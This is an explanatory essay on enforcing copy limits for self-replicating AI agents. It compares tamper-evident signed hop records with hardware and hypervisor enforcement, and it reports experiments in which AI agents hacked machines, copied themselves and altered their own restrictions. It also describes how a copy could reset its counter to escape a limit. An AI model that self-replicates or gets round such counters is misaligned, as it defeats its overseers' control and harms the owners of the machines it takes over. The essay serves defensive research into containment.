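# Tamper-evidence versus tamper-prevention for counters carried by self-replicating agents

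## Counters carried by programs that copy themselves

A self-replicating agent is a program that can install and start working copies of itself on other machines. Computer worms have done this for decades. In the newer kind, an AI model finds a way into a machine and sets up the copy there. To limit how far such a program spreads, someone can have it carry a counter, a number that each copy passes to the next and that determines when copying must stop. But whoever controls the program can usually change the number, and often the program itself can too.

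Suppose an agent's designer allows it four hops, each a copy to another machine. The original carries a zero, and each copy carries a number one higher than its parent's. A copy that carries a four must not copy itself again. If the copy at three overwrites its stored number with zero, its line can run four more hops, seven in all, and every number along the way is within the permitted range. A machine that receives the next copy, marked one, cannot detect from the number alone that the copy is four hops from the original. If the descendants also inherit the resetting behavior, the line can continue indefinitely.

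Designers can respond to this in three broad ways. They can keep the count out of the agent's reach, let the agent carry the count but make any change detectable on inspection, or have hosts (the machines on which copies run) and online services refuse any agent without a valid record. The second, which allows a reset and detects it afterwards, looks like the weakest. Its usefulness depends on what a record can show, how many copies exist by the time anyone looks, and what anyone can do about them then.

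### What the counters limit

The hop count is the number of copying steps between the original agent and a given copy. A limit on it caps the depth of the family tree and leaves the width alone. Suppose that every copy makes one new copy an hour. With no limit the total doubles each hour and passes 16 million after a day. With a limit of four hops, and every copy honest, the total after a day is still 12,951, because the original and the copies at hops one to three go on copying for as long as they run. (After n hours there are C(n, k) copies at hop k, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and the total is the sum for k from 0 to 4.)

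A lifetime counter deals with the width. It is a carried number that limits how long a copy may run or how many copies it may make. If each copy may make at most k copies and the hop limit is d, then the lineage, meaning the original and all its descendants, cannot exceed

1 + k + k² + … + k^d.

A limit of four hops allows 31 programs in total, including the original, if each program makes two copies, and 11,111 if each makes ten. A limit on running time bounds the lineage only if each copy inherits its parent's remaining time. If every copy starts with a fresh hour, the lineage can continue indefinitely, even if each program waits until its fifty-ninth minute to copy itself.

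All of this arithmetic assumes that each copy subtracts honestly and passes on the true remainder.

### Permits in Telescript

The idea of a carried allowance is older than AI agents. In the early 1990s, General Magic built Telescript, a system for mobile agents, which are programs that move from machine to machine while they run, with an electronic marketplace in mind. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) gives the example of a user's agent that travels to a ticket seller's computer, buys theatre seats and then goes on to a florist. Telescript's "go" instruction moves an agent, while "send" makes clones of it and dispatches them to several places at once (General Magic, *Telescript Language Reference*, 1995). Runaway copying was therefore an obvious worry. A 1994 mailing-list post, archived as *Info on Telescript*, called a secure permit system crucial for keeping agents from cloning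 themselves until something crashed.

A permit was data that defined an agent's powers and limits. It could forbid cloning, and it could set a maximum lifetime in seconds, a maximum size, and an allowance to spend on computing and other services. An interpreter on each host, called the engine, executed the agents and enforced their permits. White explains that an agent could look up its limits but not raise them, and the engine destroyed any agent that tried to exceed a quantitative limit. The place an agent visited and the wider region of the network could each impose their own permit, and the strictest value applied.

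An agent that created others had to share its allowance with them, so the allowance limited the whole lineage. The lifetime limit instead applied to each agent's age, measured in seconds since its construction. On a plain reading of General Magic's rules, a clone's age started again at zero, which is the fresh-hour problem.

A single machine could not observe some quantities, such as the number of times an agent had migrated. *D'Agents* (Gray, Kotz and colleagues, 1998) reports that Telescript tracked these with simple counters, which were decremented as the agent travelled. General Magic's manual lists no limit on hops among its permits, so this example rests on the paper's account. Simple counters were enough, the paper explains, because Telescript assumed that every machine was trustworthy. The mailing-list post's author similarly thought that no legal Telescript place could hold visiting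 agents to ransom unless somebody hacked the interpreter.

Gray and his co-authors, all at Dartmouth College, were building a mobile-agent system. They worried about an agent that creates two child agents on different machines, each of which creates two more, and so on. Such agents could fill the network without putting much load on any one machine. Within a single organisation, their system handled this with a list that travelled with the agent and recorded the maximum allowance and the amount used for each resource. Each host updated the list, and the system terminated any agent that exceeded an allowance. Gray and his co-authors concluded that when machines distrust one another, the receiving host must in effect ignore the list, because it cannot verify that the sending host updated it accurately.

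They were thinking mainly of dishonest machines that tamper with honest agents. But when a self-replicating agent takes over its host, the program with a reason to change the count controls the machine that was supposed to keep it. The host that receives the agent is no better able to check the count than before.

### A lock and a seal

Gray and colleagues proposed detecting a hostile machine's changes to an agent as soon as possible, ideally when the agent reaches the next machine. They did not expect to prevent such changes without special hardware in every host. The thin wire seal on an electricity meter also serves to detect tampering, since anyone with pliers can cut it but the cut is visible afterwards. A padlock on the meter cupboard, by contrast, prevents tampering by keeping the householder out.

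Tamper-prevention works like a padlock, stopping anyone from changing the count without authority. With tamper-evidence, as with a wire seal, someone can change the count, but a later inspection can detect it. A seal is useful only if someone inspects it. Seals work on electricity meters because a meter reader visits, and because the company knows where the householder lives and can send a bill. An agent's counter needs a checker, meaning any person, machine or service that inspects a copy's record and can act on what it finds. Even a good seal does not ensure that a checker will ever meet a given copy, or that it can do anything about the copy's relatives.

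A seal must also be hard to replace, or the householder can fit a new one. Digital seals get this property from cryptography, starting with the hash, a short string of characters that a standard procedure computes from a piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, changing a single digit gives a very different one, and with a sound procedure nobody can in practice construct other data to match a given hash. A hash alone does not protect a counter, because an agent that changes a three to a zero can also compute the hash of the zero.

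A digital signature adds a secret private key, which the signer holds, and a matching public key, which the signer publishes. In PGP, the encryption program that Gray and colleagues used, the sender's software computes a hash of the message and encrypts the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those data. The protection depends heavily on where the private key is kept, because an agent that carries the key can sign a false count as easily as a true one.

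A hash chain is a sequence of entries in which each contains the hash of the one before. If someone alters the second entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the third. The forger can correct the third entry, but that changes its hash too, so every later entry must also be corrected. A program can do this in an instant. The forgery fails only if it needs a signature that the forger cannot make, or if someone else has kept a later hash for comparison. A hop record applies the same idea to copying. It has one entry for each hop, and a checker can follow the entries back towards the original.

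### What AI agents can now do

For a long time, the only programs that spread by breaking into machines were worms that used attacks their programmers had written in advance. In 2026 Palisade Research, a security research lab, tested whether AI models could work out how to break into a machine and copy themselves to it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the researchers placed an agent on one machine and a web application with a single security flaw on another. They used one prompt to instruct the agent to break in, find the login credentials, and install a full working copy of itself on the target: the model's weights (the large file of numbers that makes up the model), the software that runs them, and the program that lets the model issue commands. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

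Openly published models such as Alibaba's Qwen could copy their own weights. Claude and GPT models could not, because their makers do not release the weights, so those agents installed a Qwen model instead. The test therefore measured whether they could break in and set up another model, but not whether they could copy themselves.

| Model | Weights copied | Runs | Refusals | Working replicas in the remaining runs |
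|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 36 | 0 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 43 | 6 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 40 | 4 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 50 | 3 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 82 | 46 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 11 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in the nine months between Anthropic's release of Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The percentages are rough because each model had only about 36 runs, but an increase from 2 successes to 29 is far too large to be chance. The last part of the gain came from the copying, since Opus 4.5 had already taken full control of the target in all 37 of its runs and mostly failed later, at getting the installed model to respond.

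The experiment closest to the four-hop case used Qwen3.6-27B and four rented machines. Air and colleagues started the agent once, in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy went on to Finland, and the next to India, through a different flaw each time, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers ended the run there, with the last copy still able to attack. Every copy received the same prompt, so nothing in the prompt showed a copy how far along the chain it was; the researchers did the counting. (A separate experiment, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), likewise numbered generations by hops from the attacker's machine, on a network of 33 hosts.)

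The targets were easy to attack because Air and colleagues gave each one a single simple flaw and left out the firewalls, rate limits and intrusion detection that real systems have. The prompt also named the machine to attack. A host needed a powerful graphics processor and enough disk space for the weights, about 119 gigabytes for the larger Qwen model. The researchers think that finding exposed, exploitable machines with this hardware is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

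Palisade also published a simulator that combines the measured success rates and copying times. Opus produced 13,000 replicas in twelve hours in the simulator, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. That is a doubling about every 53 minutes, which fits the 30 to 60 minutes each replication took in the tests. But the simulator assumes an endless supply of equally weak targets, and the researchers call its result an upper limit. Watkins, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, judged the threat less urgent for now than ransomware or stolen credentials.

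The shortage of suitable hosts may ease. On October 12, 2026, Anthropic reported experiments on poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with under 30 billion parameters could manage the individual steps but struggled to complete the full sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security steps removed.

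For a carried counter, the control Palisade's agents gained over their targets matters more than how weak those targets were. The agents had root access, which is full administrative control of the machine, and they had installed the software that ran the next copy. A Telescript agent, by contrast, ran inside an interpreter that somebody else had set up, and that interpreter subtracted from the agent's counter. A hop limit in one of Palisade's agents would be a line in its prompt or a number in a file, both stored on a disk where the agent could rewrite them.

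## The case for keeping the count where the agent cannot change it

A limit on copying has to take effect before the copy starts. If a copy at the fourth hop makes a fifth, the fifth can make more, and when a checker finds the overwritten counter a day later, there may be hundreds of programs instead of one. On this view, something other than the agent should hold the count and, once it runs out, withhold whatever a new copy needs.

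Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) described a hop limit of this kind for computers with many users. Under its "flow distance" policy, the system records how many times the contents of each file or running program have passed between users. Each sharing adds one to this distance, and a program's output takes the highest distance among its inputs. If a program at distance 2 reads another user's file at distance 8, the program moves to 9, and everything it writes afterwards starts at 9 or more. The system makes information unusable once its distance exceeds a set threshold. A virus cannot lower its own distance, because the system keeps the count.

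Cohen also saw drawbacks. Any two users can share directly, so even a threshold of one lets a virus reach everyone its author shares with. He concluded that tracking information flow exactly is computationally intractable, and that less precise versions make a system less usable over time. Flow distance has this second problem because distances never fall, so harmless files move towards the threshold along with infected ones.

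### Why software cannot keep its own count

Whoever controls the machine can reset the counter without finding it, even if the designer has hidden it by encrypting it or scrambling the code around it. They can save the whole program while the count is zero, let it run, and then restore the saved version. The restored program is identical to the one that ran before, so no test inside it can detect that it has run before. It could contact a server that records earlier runs, but then the server would be keeping the count.

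In *One-Time Programs* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum set out to design programs that a user could run only once, or only k times, such as for electronic coins that nobody can spend twice. Since software "can always be copied and run again", they added a piece of hardware and tried to make it as simple as possible.

A one-time memory is a device that holds two secret keys and a single tamper-proof bit that starts at 0. The user submits a choice, 0 or 1. The device checks that the tamper-proof bit is still 0, changes it to 1, and releases the key that matches the choice. Every later request produces an error, and the other key never leaves the device.

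To build a one-time program, a compiler scrambles an ordinary program so that running it on an input requires one key for each bit of that input. In outline, an eight-bit input needs eight of these memories. A user who has collected the keys for 10110010 cannot run the program on any other input, because that would require at least one key that a spent memory will not release. The user can repeat the run on the same input, but gets the same answer.

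So the construction limits how many different answers a user can get, but not how often the code runs. That makes it a poor wrapper for a whole agent, and running a large AI model in scrambled form would also take an enormous amount of computation. It would be better suited to a small task that copying depends on. Goldwasser and colleagues mention the temporary transfer of cryptographic powers as one application. A designer could, for example, give an agent two one-time programs that each sign a birth certificate for one child. The agent could then obtain only two certificates, though this would limit copying only if hosts refused to run a child without one.

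A more obvious solution was to run the program on a physically shielded processor with a counter inside, but Goldwasser and colleagues thought this too complex and expensive. They also worried about side channels, which are leaks through things like a chip's power use or timing. A shielded processor uses its secret decryption key at every step, and if that key leaks, all the protection is lost. A one-time memory never touches the key it does not release. It is secure as long as untouched memory stays secret and nobody can reset the one bit, which may even be readable.

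The device is simple, but nobody seems to make it. Green (2022), in a blog post also called *One-Time Programs*, wrote that the required hardware does not exist, and that his team had therefore asked whether components already in phones and cloud services could be used instead.

### A counter that only goes up

Monotonic counters, which can go up but never down, exist in hardware. In *Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects using a TPM*, Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues (2006) require that such a counter keep its value when the power is off, that no sequence of commands return it to an earlier value, and that commands arriving together take effect one at a time. A TPM, or Trusted Platform Module, is a small security chip found in many personal computers.

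The main purpose of such a counter is to stop rollback, in which someone restores an earlier saved state. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the attack with an account that holds 300. The attacker pays out 100 and then 200, restarts the program with the state it saved at the beginning, and has 300 to spend again. Signing the balance does not help because, as Sarmenta and colleagues point out, the old balance is out of date but its signature is genuine.

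The same attack works on an allowance of copies. Suppose that an agent may make three copies and that the hardware counter stands at 10. A protected program on the host manages the allowance, and the defence works as follows:

1. The protected program saves "three copies left, counter 10", encrypted and authenticated so that nobody else can edit it.
2. Before the agent makes a copy, the program saves "two copies left, counter 11" and raises the hardware counter to 11.
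3. The agent makes the copy.
4. Someone restores the older file, with its three copies, and restarts the program.
5. The program compares the 10 in the file with the 11 in the hardware, and stops.

The comparison has to happen where the host's owner cannot interfere with it. Matetic and colleagues used Intel SGX, a processor feature that runs a program in a region of memory, called an enclave, that even the operating system cannot read or change.

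This protects a count on one machine. An agent that copies itself to another machine also has to prove its count to a stranger. *TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) describes a small device that could do this, little more than a counter and a secret key, which a user could attach by USB. The user gives the device the hash of a message and a new counter value. The device checks that the new value is no lower than the current one, signs a statement containing the old value, the new value and the hash, and sets the counter to the new value. Once it has tied a counter value to a message, it can never tie that value to a different message.

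Applied to copying, this could work like a numbered book of birth certificates. A parent would need a signed certificate for each child and could not use the same number for two children, so the hosts that received the children would not need to check with each other. Exact copies of a program have the same hash, so each certificate would also have to name something unique to the child, such as its host. In Levin and colleagues' design, a second counter numbers every counter the device has ever created, so a counter that is deleted and replaced gets a different identity. A checker would still need to know which identity belonged to the agent, or the agent could create a new counter and start again from zero.

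Matetic and colleagues tested Intel's own counter service and found that each increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds and that the memory wore out after about 1.05 million writes. A program that saved its state four times a second would reach that limit in days. These constraints hardly matter for counting copies, since an agent that copied itself once an hour would need 120 years to wear out the memory. A more serious weakness is that reinstalling Intel's platform software, or removing the battery from the computer's main board, deleted all the counters. An agent with full administrative control might be able to reinstall the software without help.

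ROTE, a system from Matetic and colleagues, keeps the count on a group of machines. When a protected program changes its state, the group's other members record the new count, and the program continues only after enough of them confirm. After a restart, it must get the latest count from them. On a local network this took one or two milliseconds. A group needs f + 2u + 1 assisting machines to cope with f compromised members and u unreachable ones, so four are enough for one of each. According to the researchers, an attacker can defeat the scheme only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. A worm that controlled the whole group might be able to do that, which is a good reason to keep some members on a network the worm cannot reach.

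A counter that stops rollback may still fail against cloning, where someone starts two instances of the protected program from the same up-to-date state. The saved number matches the hardware counter in both instances. If the program checks this only when it starts, each instance has the full allowance of three copies. Checking and raising the counter before every copy fixes this, because once one instance raises the counter, the other's saved number no longer matches.

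Designers can overlook cloning even when they prevent rollback. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, examined 72 applications and found 14 open to cloning, including 3 that used a monotonic counter and were safe from rollback. One application, Proof of Luck, prevented cloning by reserving every hardware counter on the machine when it started. This stopped a second instance from starting, but it also stopped every other program on the machine from using a counter. The paper adds that hardware counters are not available for SGX in the cloud, where many AI agents run, and that it is hard to find a trusted outside party to keep the count instead.

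### Copies that do not need the counter

All of these designs limit only the copies that run on suitable hardware and cannot proceed without consulting it. Sarmenta and colleagues describe the TPM as a passive chip, which responds to requests from the main processor but cannot start anything itself or stop the processor from running a program. One of Palisade's agents, with root access to the machine and its weights in an ordinary file, could start a copy without sending the chip a request.

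The designer would have to make the copy depend on the chip. Sarmenta and colleagues proposed "count-limited objects", which are encrypted keys or data that the chip will use only while a counter is within a set range. In one example, a mobile agent carries its owner's private keys. The agent can use the keys while it runs on a host, but the host cannot use them after the agent leaves, even if it kept a copy of the agent and its encrypted keys. Another kind of count-limited object can move from chip to chip indefinitely, with at most n usable copies at any moment. If every working agent needed one of these, n would cap the number of working agents, however far removed they were from the original. The proposal depended on functions that the TPM of the time lacked.

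For an AI agent, the natural thing to protect this way is the key that decrypts the model's weights, because a copy could not start without it. The decrypted weights would have to stay inside protected hardware the whole time, because whoever controls a machine that holds them in ordinary memory can save them unencrypted and run them elsewhere. This protection does not work for an openly published model such as Qwen, because anyone can download the weights unencrypted.

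A hardware counter can be perfectly accurate for the copies that use it and still have no effect on the rest. This limitation is more serious than worn-out memory or slow increments, which better engineering can fix.

### Containing a worm from outside

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes a worm that researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere built and had to contain. The worm did not depend on anyone's permission, and it used an openly available language model that fits on a single graphics processor. The researchers released it 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines (simulated computers running on a smaller number of real ones). On average, it gained administrative control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or about 62 percent of the network. It reached 5.1 generations on average, with a maximum of seven in two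 of the runs.

Every machine on the network had at least one exploitable weakness, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. Even so, the worm took about five days to reach half the network. These results are better evidence that such a program can keep copying itself for several generations than of how fast it would spread through a defended company.

For a hop limit, the more useful part of the paper is how the researchers contained the worm. The agent sometimes altered its own code, including restrictions built into it, so the researchers assumed it could switch off any safeguard inside a virtual machine. They required containment to sit in "a privilege domain the agent cannot reach". In their laboratory this was the hypervisor, the software on the physical computer that runs the virtual machines. An agent with root access to a virtual machine would still need to exploit a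 separate flaw in the virtualisation layer to reach the hypervisor.

The hypervisor blocked all outgoing traffic that the researchers had not explicitly allowed. When the worm requested software from the internet, a proxy supplied stored copies, so no request left the laboratory. Other rules stopped the laboratory's own servers from connecting to the outside, and a watchdog process checked the routing every 60 seconds and repaired it when needed.

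The researchers added a launch permit, which resembles the admission scheme a hop limit would need. Before an agent could run, it had to get permission from a service on the hypervisor, which approved only requests from inside the test network. The agent could not alter the service, but the instruction to contact it was in the agent's own source code, and the researchers acknowledged that a malicious person could remove that instruction. They relied on the permit only to prevent accidents, such as somebody starting the worm on a laptop. The traffic filter was much stronger because it applied whether or not the agent cooperated.

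Both the count and the mechanism that stops the next copy have to be out of the agent's reach. A hypervisor could meet both conditions if it kept the count and controlled whether a new virtual machine could start or receive data.

A design can easily miss this. In AI Replication Sandbox, a much smaller simulation project by an individual developer, a controller limits the depth of copying, the number of replicas and the time between copies, and signs a document for each new worker. But the workers run in the same process as the controller and, according to the project's *Threat Model & Limitations*, can technically bypass the software that manages them. The project is a testbed for policies, and its documentation recommends real isolation for any deployment.

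### Approving each copy or capping the total

Even if the enforcement is sound and every new copy needs permission, the controller still has to decide which requests to approve. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) shows how judging each request on its merits can fail. Takashita is at Waseda University's School of Law and did the work independently of any laboratory. The calculation uses a branching process, a standard tool in probability theory, so readers can check it.

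Let each agent make b requests to start a copy, and let the controller approve each one independently with probability a. An agent then has ab children on average, and generation n has (ab)ⁿ members on average. If ab is below 1, the generations shrink and the lineage dies out. Its average total size, including the original, is 1/(1 − ab), which comes to ten agents when ab is 0.9. If ab is above 1, the lineage has some chance of growing without limit. The threshold is therefore

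a = 1/b.

The chance of dying out, q, follows from a short argument. For the lineage to end, each of the b requests must either fail, with probability 1 − a, or succeed and produce a child whose own lineage ends, with probability aq. So q is the smallest solution of

q = (1 − a + aq)ᵇ.

With two requests per agent and 55 percent approval, q is (0.45/0.55)², or about 0.67, so the lineage escapes control about 33 percent of the time. Takashita also simulated the process, counting a run as an escape if it reached 100,000 agents, and the results closely match the formula.

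| Requests per agent (b) | Threshold (1/b) | Approval rate (a) | Average children (ab) | Simulated runs that escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 0.9 | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 1.1 | 33% |
| 4 | 25% | 22.5% | 0.9 | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 27.5% | 1.1 | 23% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 11.3% | 0.9 | 0% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 13.8% | 1.1 | 21% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 3.0 | 97% |

In the last row the controller refuses more than 60 percent of all requests, and the lineage still escapes almost every time. Takashita concludes that denial is unnecessary below the threshold and insufficient above it. The first half of that conclusion is badly worded, because when agents make eight requests each, the refusals keep the average below one child. The calculation does show that no single refusal matters much, and that a person who approves "only the reasonable ones" has chosen a value for a without measuring it.

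The model probably flatters the controller, because it treats b as fixed. The controller chooses a, but the agent may be able to choose b. If the controller refuses 99 percent of requests and each agent makes 200, the average is two children. An agent that can repeat a refused request as often as it likes will eventually get past any approval rate above zero. (A controller that refused identical requests consistently would do better than one that decided each afresh.)

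Above the threshold, Takashita finds that the process is contained only by a finite budget of activations, meaning a cap on the total number of agents that may ever start. With an average of two children, the lineage escaped 90 percent of the time without a cap and never escaped with a cap of 4,096 activations. The cap guarantees containment here, since 100,000 agents cannot exist if only 4,096 may start. It works for any a and any b, and it does not require the controller to judge requests well. The controller would also have little time to correct a bad approval rate, since escaping lineages with an average of three children passed 100,000 agents in a median of 11 generations.

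The whole lineage has to share one budget, because a fresh budget for every copy would not limit the total, just as a fresh hour for every copy would not. Parents could divide the budget among their children, as in Telescript, but each division would have to happen on a machine the agent does not control. The simplest arrangement is a single counter, kept in one place, that must be incremented for every new copy anywhere.

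### Nobody to hold the count

One team owned every machine in the Toronto laboratory, so it was clear who should keep the count and who could enforce it. A company that runs agents on its own servers is in much the same position. It can put the budget in the hypervisor or in the service that starts new agents, so the case for prevention there is very strong.

Elsewhere, there may be nobody to hold the authoritative count. A cloud provider could count the copies on its own machines, since customers normally can't tamper with its hypervisors, but it would not know how many were running at a competitor or on an office computer. A ROTE group protects only the programs enrolled in it. Service providers could turn away agents without valid permits, but *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes a worm that runs its own model on stolen machines and needs no account with an AI company.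 The paper concludes that AI companies' controls would not help stop the worm even if they worked perfectly, and that there is no single point from which anyone could shut it down.

In Palisade's chain of four machines, even if the designer of a hop limit had kept the true count on a well-protected server in Canada, the copy in India could have made another copy without contacting that server.

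## The case for records that reveal a changed count

A signed record can go with an agent to places a central counter cannot reach. Suppose each machine in Palisade's chain had added a signed entry when the agent copied itself onward, and the agent could not forge the signatures. Anyone who found the copy in India could then have counted and checked the entries without contacting Canada. The agent could still have edited its record, but the edit would have been visible.

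In the late 1990s, researchers working on mobile agents turned to records that reveal tampering. Their standard example was a shopping agent, which leaves its owner's computer, visits several shops' computers to collect prices, and returns with the offers. The owner may be offline the whole time. Each shop's computer runs the agent, so a dishonest shop can find a rival's lower price in the agent's data and raise it before sending the agent on.

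### An agent on somebody else's machine

Gray and colleagues could not prevent tampering, so they hoped to detect it. They proposed that the next honest machine terminate or repair a changed agent. They doubted that a complete technical solution would ever exist, and expected protection to depend partly on social and legal pressure.

*Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), Special Publication 800-19 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction. Defences that protect a machine from a visiting agent mostly prevent harm, for instance by confining the agent to a restricted area, whereas defences that protect the agent mostly detect harm afterwards, because the machine has complete control over the agent and the agent has none over the machine. NIST withdrew the guide in 2018, saying that computing had become much more complex, but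 this imbalance of control remains.

An ordinary digital signature can protect the part of an agent that never changes. The owner signs the code before the agent leaves, and any host can verify the signature. A hop count changes at every stop, so the owner cannot sign it in advance. Jansen and Karygiannis point out that when an agent reaches its third machine, the owner's signature is still valid for the original code and data but does not cover anything the agent produced on the second machine. They knew of no general way to detect malicious changes to that newer data.

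One partial remedy was state appraisal, which tests whether an agent's data look reasonable. The agent's author and owner write tests that each host runs when the agent arrives, and the host withholds privileges from an agent that fails. A test could require the hop count to be a whole number from zero to four, but a count that the agent had reset to zero would pass. To distinguish a false zero from a true one, a checker needs evidence of the earlier count.

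### A new key at every stop

Bennet Yee, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, proposed a way to preserve such evidence, which he called partial result authentication codes. It uses a message authentication code, or MAC, a short tag that a program computes from some data and a secret key. Only someone with the key can compute or check the tag. Yee's agents change the key at each stop and erase the old one. If an agent used one key for its whole journey, the first hostile host could read that key and forge every earlier tag.

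Gunupudi and Tate (2004), in *Performance Evaluation of Data Integrity Mechanisms for Mobile Agents*, set out the procedure in formulas. For a hop count it would go like this:

1. The owner picks a random key k₁, keeps a copy, and gives the key to the agent.
2. At the first host, the agent writes "hop 1" and adds the tag MAC(k₁, "hop 1").
3. The agent computes the next key, k₂ = h(k₁), where h is a hash function, and erases k₁.
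4. At the second host, the agent writes "hop 2", tags it with k₂, computes k₃ = h(k₂), and erases k₂. It continues in the same way at every later host.
5. When the agent comes home, the owner computes all the keys again from k₁ and checks every tag.

Anyone who has k₂ can compute k₃, but computing k₂ from k₃ is infeasible. A hostile third host that finds k₃ in the agent can therefore forge the third entry and, since k₄ = h(k₃), all later ones. It cannot forge the tags on the first two entries, because the agent erased k₁ and k₂ before arriving. This property is called forward integrity, and it means that nobody can alter entries made before a compromise without being detected. Hohlfeld, Ojha and Yee (2002), in *Security in the Sanctuary System*, compare it to methods that update a secret at the end of each time period, so that a thief who steals today's secret cannot forge yesterday's records.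 In their system, earlier hosts take the place of earlier periods.

All this depends on erasing the key. A hostile host can save a copy while the agent is there. Zhou, Onieva and Lopez explain in *Protecting Free Roaming Agents against Result-Truncation Attack* that the host can then rewrite a whole series of entries without the owner noticing if the agent returns, or if it visits a second host that conspires with the first.

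A self-replicating agent can rewrite its record at any time without a conspirator, because it can keep k₁ and compute every later key from it. Yee's method would still help with an agent that follows its instructions at first and stops later. If the earlier copies erased their keys, an attacker who captures the copy at hop 4 cannot alter the first three entries.

Copying also complicates erasing keys. A shopping agent leaves each host for good, while a self-replicating agent stays and may make another copy later. If it keeps the key it gave its first child, it can forge that child's entries. The designer could fix this by having the agent compute two new keys from the old one each time it copies itself, one for the child and one for itself, and then erase the old one.

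The other drawback is that only the owner can check the tags. Checking them requires k₁, which the owner cannot publish because anyone who had it could forge the whole record. Yee's codes are therefore useful only if the agent, or somebody who finds it, brings the record to the owner.

### Signatures from the hosts

*Protecting the computation results of free-roaming agents* (Karjoth, Asokan and Gülcü, 1998) builds on Yee's idea with a family of four protocols. In the simplest, each host signs its entry with its own private key, so the agent carries no signing key that an attacker could steal or that the agent could misuse.

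Each entry also contains a link to its neighbours. Al-Jaljouli (2004), in *A Proposed Security Protocol for Data Gathering Mobile Agents*, gives this link as

Cₙ = h(Mₙ₋₁, iₙ₊₁),

where Mₙ₋₁ is the previous host's complete signed entry and iₙ₊₁ is the name of the next host. The current host encrypts its offer so that only the owner can read it, and signs the encrypted offer together with Cₙ.

Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so a host cannot change its entry undetected after the next host has written its own. Suppose a shop quotes 100 and the agent moves on to a rival. If the shop later gets the agent back and lowers its quote to 90, the new entry no longer matches the hash in the rival's entry, and the shop cannot correct that hash without the rival's private key. Each entry also names the host that may write the next one, so a third shop cannot insert an offer between the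 two.

This part of the design is very solid. Blanqui (2002), in *Theory P2*, wrote a computer-checked proof for a close relative of this protocol, on the assumption that the hash function is perfect. According to the proof, nobody can replace any single entry except the newest and still have a valid chain. The newest entry is an exception because no later entry contains its hash yet, so the host that wrote it can still write a different one. (Removing entries is another matter, and researchers later found ways for cooperating hosts to do it.)

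Two of the protocols are for hosts that have no published keys. In one, each host encrypts its entry for the owner and passes along a secret hash chain, which only the owner can check. In the other, each host creates a new key pair for the next host and puts the public key in its own signed entry. Anyone can then verify the whole chain starting from the owner's public key. But a host that creates the next host's private key can also use it, so an agent that took over one host could sign the next entry, create the key for the one after that, and so on. For a hop record, the hosts' keys have to come from somewhere other than the previous host.

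### Three strengths of forward integrity

Yee's codes and the signed chains offer different degrees of protection. Zwierko and Kotulski's *Security of mobile agents* defines these degrees as follows, for a chain of entries numbered from 0.

- **Weak forward integrity:** if host n is the first dishonest host, nobody can alter entries 0 to n − 1 without detection.
- **Strong forward integrity:** when the agent is at host n, nobody can alter any earlier entry without detection, even if dishonest hosts cooperate or the agent visits one of them twice.
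- **Publicly verifiable forward integrity:** any host that receives the agent can check that the earlier entries are intact.

Suppose an agent visits five hosts, and the second and fourth conspire. Under Yee's scheme, the second host saves k₂, computes k₃ from it, and sends k₃ to the fourth, which uses it to forge the honest third host's entry. Weak forward integrity permits this because the third host comes after the first dishonest one. With signatures, the conspirators can't forge the entry because neither has the third host's private key.

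Public verification mattered less for shopping agents, because the owner was going to inspect the offers anyway. For self-replicating agents it is probably the most important of the three, since whoever finds a copy is likely to be a stranger to its designer. But public verification reduces privacy. The protocol that Blanqui analysed gives it up in order to hide the shops' identities from everyone except the owner. A hop record has to show which machines signed it, so every host that handles a copy can see where that copy's ancestors ran.

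### A record from three hosts

Suppose a designer releases an agent with a limit of four hops. It copies itself to a machine called Ash, from there to Birch, then to Cedar, and finally to Dogwood, where the administrator inspects the record. Each host signs an entry when the copy it is running makes the next copy. The entry for hop n is

Eₙ = Signₙ(H(Eₙ₋₁), hostₙ, n, hostₙ₊₁),

where H is the hash function and Signₙ stands for the items in brackets together with host n's signature on them. This follows the path histories that Jansen and Karygiannis describe, in which every host signs its own name, the next host's name and the previous entry. The hop number is an addition. The designer signs a starting entry, E₀, with the number 0 and Ash's name.

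With short invented hashes in place of real ones, the record that reaches Dogwood looks like this:

| Entry | Hash of previous entry | Host | Hop | Next host | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E₀ | none | Designer's machine | 0 | Ash | Designer's |
| E₁ | 4b1e | Ash | 1 | Birch | Ash's |
| E₂ | c07a | Birch | 2 | Cedar | Birch's |
| E₃ | 9f42 | Cedar | 3 | Dogwood | Cedar's |

For each entry after the first, the administrator checks that the signature is valid, that the stored hash matches the previous entry, that the hop number is one higher than the previous entry's, and that the host is the one listed as next in the previous entry. All the entries pass. The last hop number is 3, so the copy on Dogwood is at hop 4 and must not copy itself again.

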